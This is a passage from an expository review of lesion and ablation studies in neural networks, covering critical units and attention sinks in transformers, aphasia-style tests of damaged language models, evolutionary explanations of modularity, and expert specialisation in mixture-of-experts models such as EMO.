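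Calling the transformer's response "repair" is misleading, because neither rescaling nor a counterweight needs to detect damage. Rescaling happens whenever the residual stream changes size, and a counterweight responds to a signal's strength whether an experimenter or an ordinary prompt weakened it. "Repair" would be a somewhat better word for a backup taking over a missing component's job, and the evidence doesn't rule out such backups.

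### Why one ablation can mislead

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating the main heads would even have made them look slightly harmful.

The choice of substitute value can cause errors in either direction. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activity to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2 for the true statement. This supplies twice the normal signal for the wrong answer instead of just removing the signal, so the neuron looks more important than it is. For the false statement, the same change gives a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal, so the model may give the right answer with a larger lead than before.

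Replacing the activity with its average avoids this problem if the average is near the midpoint for every pair, but often it is not. In GPT-2 Small, using the average put one core head outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs, and the other outside it for 8%. Copying the activity from a random prompt in the same task gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on the kind of prompt drawn.

Rushing and Nanda think these errors matter less when researchers only want to know whether a component belongs in a circuit. The most important components usually remain easy to identify even after partial repair, but borderline ones may be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding normalisation fixed during the experiment. Comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect would also show how much the model compensated, and testing several strengths of ablation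 would show whether compensation set in gradually or all at once.

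## Gradual decline and sudden collapse under damage

Varying the strength of an ablation also shows how quickly a network fails as the damage grows. Connectionists expected artificial networks to degrade gracefully, much as Lashley's rats did, because these networks spread their knowledge over many units and connections. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, pointed out that a network that degrades this way can be in many states between perfect performance and total failure. Researchers can compare the errors it makes in those states with the errors of people with brain damage.

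### A damaged network that misreads words

Plaut and Shallice describe a 1986 test by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. Their network learned to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words through 20 intermediate units, with each meaning coded as a set of features. Removing single units made only 1.4% of the answers wrong, compared with the 5% expected if each unit had stored one word.

Hinton and Tim Shallice later applied this approach to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Someone with deep dyslexia may read NIGHT as "sleep", an error of meaning, or BADGE as "bandage", a visual error. Some errors, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt", are both. Almost all patients make both kinds of error, although the two kinds seem to come from different faults. One explanation is that a stroke often damages several neighbouring regions with separate functions.

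In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network* (1991), Hinton and Shallice trained a network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning. The network's units feed back to one another, so its activity changes over several cycles until it settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Each attractor represents the meaning of one word, and any starting pattern close enough to an attractor settles into it. Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network in different places.

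Damage to virtually any part of the network caused semantic, visual and mixed errors. Even damage near the output sometimes caused purely visual errors. Attractors can explain this. "Cat" and "cot" have similar spellings, so the network starts settling from similar patterns for both words. If damage shifts the boundary between the two attractors, "cat" may end up with the meaning of "cot", even though the network processed its spelling correctly. After severe damage, the network could sometimes still identify a word's category when it could no longer identify the word.

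Plaut and Shallice attributed these results to four properties: distributed representations, learning by gradient descent, attractors for word meanings, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. Transformers share the first two, but a single forward pass does not settle into an attractor over repeated cycles, so the results may not carry over.

Distributed knowledge does not guarantee a gradual decline either. In people and animals, damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic, while the same amount of damage on one side often has little effect. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found the same difference in a distributed attractor network and in simpler networks without feedback (*Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*). This contradicts a strict version of mass action, in which only the amount of damage matters.

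### Removing heads and layers

Transformers tolerate some kinds of damage very well. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2019 in which models lost most of their attention heads with little effect. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers, then briefly fine-tuned the models to repair the damage. They reported little loss on question-answering tests until up to half of the layers were gone. In *Uncovering the redundancy in Transformers* (2026), Shwai He and colleagues showed that large models can also do without many of their attention layers.

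The residual stream helps explain this tolerance. Removing a layer removes only what that layer would have added, and the rest of the stream still reaches later layers. If each layer's addition is small, the model can lose several layers without much effect, whether or not its knowledge is spread evenly.

In the 2024 experiments, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This is also not quite graceful degradation, because the decline wasn't gradual and because fine-tuning let the models relearn some of what they had lost.

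### Collapse after losing three units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest damage that would make a model fail. They added random noise to the vectors of a short text 100 times and ranked the model's units by how much their activity changed. They then set units to zero one by one in that order until perplexity reached ten times its normal value. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

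In Qwen2.5-72B, masking three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. The increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude mentioned in the abstract comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B, where masking three units raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing at random among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 256,000, so the damaged model was confidently wrong rather than just uncertain.

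Not all of the 21 models failed so dramatically. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 masked units, and its perplexity rose only from 7 to 101. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one, they found no sufficient set among the model's 1,000 top-ranked units.

Where a collapse did occur, it was sudden. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% after the loss of one critical unit, 46% after two and 0.0005% after three. The second loss lowered the log-odds, which do not flatten out near 0% or 100%, by 1.2 points and the third lowered them by 12, so the jump is not just a result of turning scores into probabilities.

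Qin and colleagues also masked every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of masked units.

| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Any one of the four units is enough to keep the model working, as redundancy predicts. This counts against the suggestion that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, because losing one should then disable the rest. The units could also all contribute to a single signal that only has to stay above some minimum.

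Another of their experiments supports the second possibility. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activity of all seven critical units raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reducing their activity to 30% raised perplexity to 2,194, and setting it to zero raised perplexity to 3.9 million. Reversing the sign of their activity raised perplexity only to 26. If the units carried ordinary information, reversing their activity should do more harm than removing it, so the size of their activity seems to matter much more than its sign.

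After masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks, including a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. The Llama model answered every sample question with a string of slashes. The models could no longer produce usable answers, but we can't tell from the scores whether they had lost their knowledge.

### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues describe the three units in Qwen2.5-72B as three of over 1.1 billion neurons. But the model has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. Qin and colleagues define a neuron only as a numbered position in a layer and do not explain how they counted over 1.1 billion.

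Most of the critical units are in the "down projection", the matrix that turns the activity of a layer's MLP neurons into an update to the residual stream. They are probably individual numbers in that update, each combining contributions from all the layer's MLP neurons, rather than MLP neurons themselves. The evidence comes from masking outputs of the "up projection", an earlier matrix in the same block. Setting one of these outputs to zero switches off a whole MLP neuron, yet masking the ten top-ranked outputs raised perplexity only from 18 to 40 in a small Qwen model and from 13 to 17 in Llama-3.2-3B.

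A single weight can be almost as important. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that deleting one weight could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. These weights are also in the down projection. A model that can do no better than guess has also collapsed, although Qin and colleagues describe the effect as only a loss of accuracy.

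### Why a few numbers matter so much

The most likely explanation involves attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the current token and the tokens before it. Even when none of them is relevant, the head must assign the full total, and it often gives much of it to the first token, which contributes little to the result. Such a token is called an attention sink.

The first token usually also has a few extremely large values in its residual stream, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as nearly constant and always in the same few positions in the vector. They act as a built-in bias that steers attention towards the sink, and they do not form in models that have explicit, trainable attention biases. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links them to super weights, which can produce them, and to other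 weights that make performance collapse when disturbed.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations first appear at one layer, and attention sinks follow in later layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested whether massive activations cause sinks by removing what the MLP adds to the first token in the layers where massive activations emerge. The sinks disappeared along with the massive activations. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* mentions a change to training that suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place, so sinks can also form without them.

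If the critical units produce massive activations, masking them would probably make many heads attend to irrelevant tokens and add misleading information to the stream. This fits the finding that the size of the units' activity matters more than its sign. It also fits Qin and colleagues' finding that one model had the same number of critical units for texts in five languages. They argue that the units are not simply outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not outliers, because a unit with an extreme value would behave much the same at any precision.

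Qin and colleagues leave the connection with attention sinks to future work. One test would be to mask the critical units only at the first token and see whether the model still collapses. Another would be to repeat the search for critical units in a model trained with explicit attention biases. If this search found no small critical set, the vulnerability would come from how transformers handle spare attention rather than from where they store knowledge.

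### Random and targeted damage

Graceful degradation is a better description of random damage. Qin and colleagues masked randomly chosen outputs of the up projection in small models, running 100 trials for each number of masked outputs.

| Outputs masked at random | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
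| 1,000 | 20.5 | 112.8 | 24.7 |

These averages can hide occasional severe failures. With 1,000 outputs masked in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity had a standard deviation of 191, larger than its average. Since perplexity cannot fall below 1, a few trials must have raised it far more than the rest.

Networks with a few hubs behave similarly. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (2001), Hawoong Jeong and colleagues studied which yeast proteins bind to one another. Most proteins have few partners, and about 21% of those with five or fewer are essential for survival, compared with about 62% of the rare proteins with more than 15. Random losses therefore usually do little harm, while losing a hub is often fatal. This is a closer biological model for the transformer results than mass action is, although the critical units in a transformer are not literally hubs. Every number in the residual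 stream is available to the same later layers, so these units differ from the rest in their influence rather than their number of connections.

Qin and colleagues compare the critical units to a proposed set of a few highly influential neurons in the brain, each controlling a specific function. That comparison is weaker, because masking the critical units disrupts everything at once.

### Giving aphasia tests to language models

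Worse perplexity or accuracy gives little indication of what kind of damage has occurred. Several groups have therefore damaged language models and scored their output with tests for aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and ungrammatically but understand language relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

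Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, fine-tuned models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia and ranked all the units by how much they contributed to learning the transcripts. They then damaged the top-ranked units in the original models, up to 2% of the total. Scores on a text-only version of a clinical test fell gradually, and faster than after the same amount of random damage.

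Broca and Wernicke damage had increasingly different effects on the overall score of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many alternative MLPs. An ordinary transformer ended with similar scores under both kinds of damage. The overall score measures only the severity of aphasia. The evidence that the models' speech resembled a particular type comes mainly from their answers to "How are you today?" The intact models also scored only 94.0 to 94.8, just above the clinical cut-off of 93.8, so even slight damage could count as aphasia.

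In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) looked at individual symptoms instead. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms.

Damage to attention produced symptoms in 57% of responses, and damage to MLPs in 59%. MLP damage more often made the output vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage had more effect on fluency and word form. This difference was consistent across model families, but it was small and far from a double dissociation. For example, unclear meaning was only 2.2 percentage points more common than average after MLP damage.

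Damage to early layers caused more problems with meaning and grammar, while damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, which fits the results on layer removal.

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human texts in the same way, 1,000 of them from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
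|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find a word | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the repetition may come from generating text by always choosing the most likely next token, which encourages loops. But the symptoms also combined differently in the model samples than in the human samples. Speech-language experts scored a smaller set of texts, in which 50 of 306 human samples and none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

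### Searching for a particular type of aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched directly for attention heads whose removal would produce a chosen type of aphasia. A classifier trained on patients' speech guided the search. It also learned to recognise "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets, so that these would not be counted as aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. For example, after losing 101 heads, one Llama model could tell only a broken fragment of the Cinderella story, although it still answered that it knew it.

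However, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used, although they did damage language more generally. The two kinds of lesion also overlapped, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also in the larger one, about three times as many as expected by chance. The search had probably found heads that could make one particular answer look like Broca's aphasia, rather than heads responsible for grammar.

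Adding a direction to the residual stream worked better. The researchers calculated each direction as the average activity for patients' transcripts minus the average for healthy speakers' transcripts. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in about 64% of the answers that were not scrambles. This fits the earlier evidence that features can carry over better than individual components, although the Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar to each other.

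### Whether similar symptoms imply similar organisation

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison with patients, in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They used LLaVA, a model that can name pictures but has no system for assembling the sounds of words. They predicted that its errors would resemble patients' errors of meaning, but not their errors of sound, such as saying "mat" for "cat".

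Yang and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights and compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia. As the noise increased, the model's output changed smoothly, without a sudden collapse. For six of eight types of response, the pictures that most often produced that response in patients also tended to produce it in the model, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. As predicted, the correlations were weaker for sound-based word substitutions (0.11) and invented words unrelated to the target (0.08).

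Even so, similar errors can have different causes. One of the six matching types was nonwords that sound like the target. Yang and colleagues think patients produce these when they fail to assemble a word's sounds, whereas the model fails at an earlier stage. The errors may coincide simply because words such as "stethoscope" are difficult for both. The same could be true of the other matching types, so the correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Leaving aside failures to respond, the model's most common error on a picture was never the same as the patients'.

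Another reason for caution is that damage to almost any part of Hinton and Shallice's network produced the same mixture of errors. Someone who saw only the errors could not have worked out which part was damaged, or whether the network had separate parts for spelling and meaning.

The failed matches may be more informative, because Yang and colleagues predicted them from something the model lacks. They propose adding a component trained on the sounds of speech. If the model then made sound-based substitutions on the same pictures as patients do, that would be much better evidence that the two systems share a stage of processing. If the mismatch remained unchanged, the lack of a sound component would probably not be its cause.

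## Why modules arise, and models built from modules

An engineer can give a network a separate part for the sounds of speech, as Yang and colleagues propose. Brains and cells also divide into parts that do separate jobs, but they evolved without a designer. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts explanations of modularity into those in which it gives organisms an advantage, such as stability or faster adaptation, and those in which it is a side effect of something else, such as gene duplication. Three explanations are specific enough to apply to neural networks.

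### Watches that fall apart

Simon illustrated his argument about stable subassemblies with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting both men. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption therefore destroys only the subassembly Hora is working on.

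Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch uninterrupted with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts (Simon's figure is 44). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces, but each attempt at one succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, of Simon's paper, shows that the last step of this calculation is wrong. Simon compared the work that each man loses per interruption, about 100 parts against 5. But most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten steps, so the right comparison is the average work per attempt, about 100 steps against 10. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts is

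steps = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p

This gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of about 1,970.

Hora's advantage depends entirely on the interruptions. If the probability of an interruption were 1 in 10,000, Tempus would need about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, because joining the subassemblies takes Hora 110 extra steps.

Simon did not take the exact number seriously as an estimate for biology. The parable also assumes that stable subassemblies exist and does not explain where they come from. Its subassemblies don't need functions of their own, since any ten parts that hold together would be enough.

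### Goals that change but share subgoals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated evolution to study how modules arise. One of their tasks used a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, with certain patterns on each side counting as objects. Depending on the goal, a network had to report whether there was an object on both sides or on at least one side. These goals require different answers but share two subproblems, recognising objects on the left and on the right.

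Such simulations usually produce tangled networks when the goal stays constant. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular. When the goal kept switching between combinations of the same subgoals, the networks evolved a module for each subgoal and adapted quickly after each switch by rewiring the connections between modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

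It is less clear how often this happens in nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* linked more variable environments to more modular metabolisms in bacteria, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questioned that evidence. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) also point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that nobody knows how many environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough.

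### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation, that modules are a by-product of keeping connections few and short. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals.

They used the retina task with the constant goal of finding objects on both sides. In each run, a population of 1,000 small networks evolved for 25,000 generations. Some populations evolved for performance alone. In others, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all their connections. This cost affected only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance remained more important.

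The modularity score, Q, is the share of a network's connections that fall within modules minus the share expected in a comparable random network. For example, if a network divides into two equal halves, about 50% of random connections would fall within a half. If 90% do, Q is 0.4. To score a network, a program looks for the division into modules that gives the highest Q.

| Median result, or share of runs | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
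|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

(The last two rows come from further runs that started with networks that already performed perfectly.)

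Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at both high and low modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. The results were similar when they measured cost by the number of connections instead of their length. They did not get similar results by making mutations that delete connections ten times as common as those that add them, so the modules depended on selection for lower connection cost and not just on a supply of sparser networks.

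The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate subproblems, though less than on the retina task. A high Q therefore means that the wiring has clusters, but not that each cluster solves a separate subproblem. Even on the retina task, the left and right inputs ended up in the same module in 44% of runs with the cost.

These results conflict with the idea that modules need changing goals. With a constant goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their best, and combining the two produced more. Modules persist under varying goals because they help a population adapt, whereas under a connection cost they arise because they keep that cost low, and adaptability is a side effect. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost could create the first modules and selection for adaptability could then strengthen them.

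### What this predicts for a dense transformer

A dense transformer, the ordinary kind, uses all its weights for every token. Its training meets few of the conditions in these accounts.

Simon's argument depends on unfinished work falling apart when interrupted. Gradient descent adjusts the existing weights at each step, so a half-trained model is like a watch that holds together when its maker answers the phone. The closest thing to an interruption in training is interference, in which learning from one text undoes some of what the model learned from another. If interference were severe, keeping unrelated skills in separate weights would help.

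The account based on varying goals is harder to apply. A language model has one constant goal, predicting the next token, but it learns from a mixture of subjects that share subproblems such as grammar and counting, which resembles a set of varying goals. In the retina task, however, the same pattern can require "yes" under one goal and "no" under the other, and nothing in the input indicates which goal applies, so the network has to change when the goal does. For a language model, the prompt usually indicates what kind of text should follow, so the same weights can serve every subject. Each training update also tends to mix subjects. If changing goals produce modularity, a transformer trained on one subject at a time, in rotation, should become more modular than one trained on the same text in random order.

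Having to do several tasks at once may still encourage some modularity. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks*, simulated networks became more modular when they had to produce a second pattern of activity. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections, which suggests the effect would be weaker in a dense transformer.

The usual training loss contains no connection cost. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, but this is a poor substitute because it corresponds to a penalty on the square of each weight. One connection with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two connections with weights of ½ can have the same combined effect with a total penalty of only ½. A penalty on the number of connections would instead be twice as large for the pair. Weight decay can therefore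 favour spreading a job over more connections.

Whether modules arise may also depend on how weights change. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. When the goals were modular, only the multiplicative mutations produced modules. Multiplying a strength close to zero usually leaves it close to zero, so unneeded connections stay weak. Gradient descent is more like the additive mutations because it adds an adjustment to each weight, although its adjustments are not random.

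None of these accounts gives a strong reason to expect modules in a dense transformer, although researchers have reported some modular structure in such models. Encouraging modularity by varying goals would mean changing the order of the training text, while using a connection cost would mean penalising connections and leaving the text unchanged.

### Routing tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts from the start, because this saves computation. Each layer replaces its single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The router has a list of weights for every expert. It compares the token's vector with each list and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If pᵢ is the probability for expert i and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output, the layer adds

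sum of pᵢEᵢ(x) over the selected experts

to the residual stream. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, so that the router does not neglect most of the experts.

This architecture gives each expert its own weights but doesn't guarantee that each has a distinct function. All the experts write to the same residual stream and share the same attention heads.

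### Whether experts specialise

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology or code, or in types of token, such as punctuation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that most experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

To measure specialisation, they grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. Let P be the share of an expert's tokens in each cluster, Q the average share across all the experts in the layer, and H the midpoint between P and Q. (This Q is unrelated to the modularity score.) The specialisation score is

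score = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/H) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/H)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the expert's tokens match the layer average and 1 if they share no clusters with it. Suppose the layer's tokens divide equally between two clusters. An expert with 90% of its tokens in one cluster would score 0.15, and one with all its tokens in one cluster would score 0.31. Herbst and colleagues then subtract the score an expert would get from randomly drawn tokens.

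They applied the measure to the tokens that the router sends to an expert (input) and the tokens that the expert's output promotes (output). The table shows the scores for three experts in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer.

| Apparent job | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
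| Completing terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Recognising fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a wide variety of tokens but promotes very few, while the name expert receives a narrower range. In OLMoE's later layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

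The comparison is weaker than it looks because, if every narrow cluster lies inside a broad one, dividing the broad clusters can raise this score but never lower it. Only the size of the increase is informative, since an expert that covered a whole broad cluster evenly would show no increase. The broad clusters also don't correspond well to subjects. Herbst and colleagues' example from the set of 10 consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", so a low score across these clusters does not rule out an expert in biology.

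Herbst and colleagues also had another language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts that activated them most, then tested whether the descriptions fitted new examples. Most descriptions achieved an F1 score above 0.8. They then wrote prompts for OLMoE to suit 30 of the descriptions. The router consistently selected the matching expert, which was usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. But only eight experts are active for each token, so any active expert that supports the word at all ranks in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an average expert. The descriptions therefore predict when an expert will be active, but the researchers did not remove any experts to see what the model would lose.

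Models that also process images show broader specialisation. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined three such models, none trained to be modular. Many experts specialised strongly in either images or text. The models' internal activity grouped mainly by subject for images, such as medicine or satellite photography, and more by part of speech for text. The kind of input may therefore partly explain why earlier studies disagreed.

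### EMO: a pool of experts for each document

A subject may need nearly all of a model's experts, even if each one is a specialist. A biology question contains prepositions, names and verbs, so a model with an expert for each type of word cannot answer it with only a few experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed the training to encourage groups of experts that can work without the rest.

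The EMO model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. During training, the router must select experts for all the tokens in a document from the same pool. The pool contains the experts with the highest router probabilities, averaged over the whole document. Suppose a token's probabilities are 0.5 for an expert outside the pool, and 0.3 and 0.2 for two experts inside it. The router excludes the first expert and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

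The method relies on most documents keeping to one subject, because the model receives no subject labels. The pool size varies at random between documents because models trained with a single pool size performed worse with other sizes.

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They then chose a small set of experts for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and removed the rest. When they kept 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. When they kept 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15.

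These losses are larger than they seem, because guessing on MMLU scores 25% and the intact models scored only about 42%. With 12.5% of its experts, EMO kept about 84% of its advantage over guessing. An ordinary model that fell 15 points from 42.4% would score barely above guessing. With random sets of experts, performance also soon fell to the level of guessing, so the experts are not interchangeable copies.

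With all experts available, EMO scored slightly below the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on mathematical word problems. Small sets of its experts also did relatively badly on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which Wang and colleagues left out of the averages. Small models trained from scratch did better on these questions than sets of EMO experts of the same size. One would expect this if each set covers a particular subject.

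In EMO, tokens that used similar experts formed groups by subject, such as health or US politics, whereas in the ordinary model the groups were mostly types of word, such as prepositions. EMO also used more distinct sets of experts for different subjects, especially in later layers.

Because both models have the same architecture, the difference must come from training. Separate experts make it possible to remove part of the model cleanly, but how the model is trained largely determines whether what remains is useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training, because better methods of choosing experts afterwards did not make the ordinary model work well with only some of them. Another of their experiments suggests that a model can learn modularity late in training. They trained an ordinary model on a trillion tokens, then introduced the document pools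 for a final 50 billion, less than 5% of the total.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO's MMLU score | Score with pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

With 32 experts, the late-trained model lost 3.5 points, EMO lost 1.4, and the ordinary model lost about 10. A short final stage of training with pools therefore gave most of the benefit at this size, although training with pools from the start worked better.

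The document pools limit how many parts can work together, as a connection cost does in one of the evolutionary accounts, and they present the model with a changing series of subjects that share subproblems, as varying goals do in another. EMO does not show which effect matters more, because a document's pool imposes both at once. Pools of randomly chosen experts, or pools shared by unrelated documents, could help to separate them.

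Earlier methods assigned experts to subjects that people had chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues consider too restrictive. In *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019) similarly found that guiding evolving networks towards one recommended division into modules worked well on the retina task, where the division is obvious, but badly on a robot-walking task, where it is not. Rewarding a variety of divisions worked on both tasks.

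Keeping only the experts for one subject shows that they, together with the attention heads and the shared expert, are enough for that subject. It does not show a double dissociation, which would require removing, say, the mathematics experts and the history experts in turn. The distinction matters for one of Wang and colleagues' proposals, which is to switch off experts associated with gambling or adult content in a children's application. The remaining experts would have to work normally and be unable to supply the missing content.

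Wang and colleagues tested whether part of the model can be changed separately. They fine-tuned a set of 32 experts on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the 32 experts alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to experts that had not received the extra training.

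## Whether modules form in ordinary transformers

An ordinary transformer has no obvious boundaries like those between the experts' weights in a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers therefore have to infer any modules from the effects of damage, as neuropsychologists do with patients.

### What a double dissociation shows

Brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla also cite the reverse case, a person who had trouble recognising objects and reading words but recognised faces normally. Because either ability can fail without the other, neuropsychologists infer that the two depend on separate parts of the brain.

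The same reasoning applies to language and thought. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that arithmetic, algebra and reasoning about other minds survive severe aphasia. Showing a double dissociation also requires finding people who have lost those abilities but kept their language.

Comparing two patients on the same task is safer than comparing each patient's own scores across tasks. If each patient beats the other on one task, a single resource cannot explain the result, because the patient with more of it should do at least as well on both. But a single resource can explain why one patient does worse on task A than on task B while another does the reverse. Suppose both tasks depend on the same resource, such as memory. A patient with 80% of it left might score 60 on A and 90 on B, while a patient with 40% left scores 50 on A and 20 on B.

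Even this pattern does not prove that modules exist. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut re-examined one of the reading networks from *Deep Dyslexia*. The network has a direct route from a word's spelling to its meaning, and a set of "clean-up" units that pull a rough pattern of meaning towards the nearest attractor. Concrete words have richer meanings than abstract ones, so they rely more on the clean-up units. When Plaut damaged the direct route, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones, because the clean-up units could still correct many of the errors. When he severely damaged the clean-up units, it read abstract words better.

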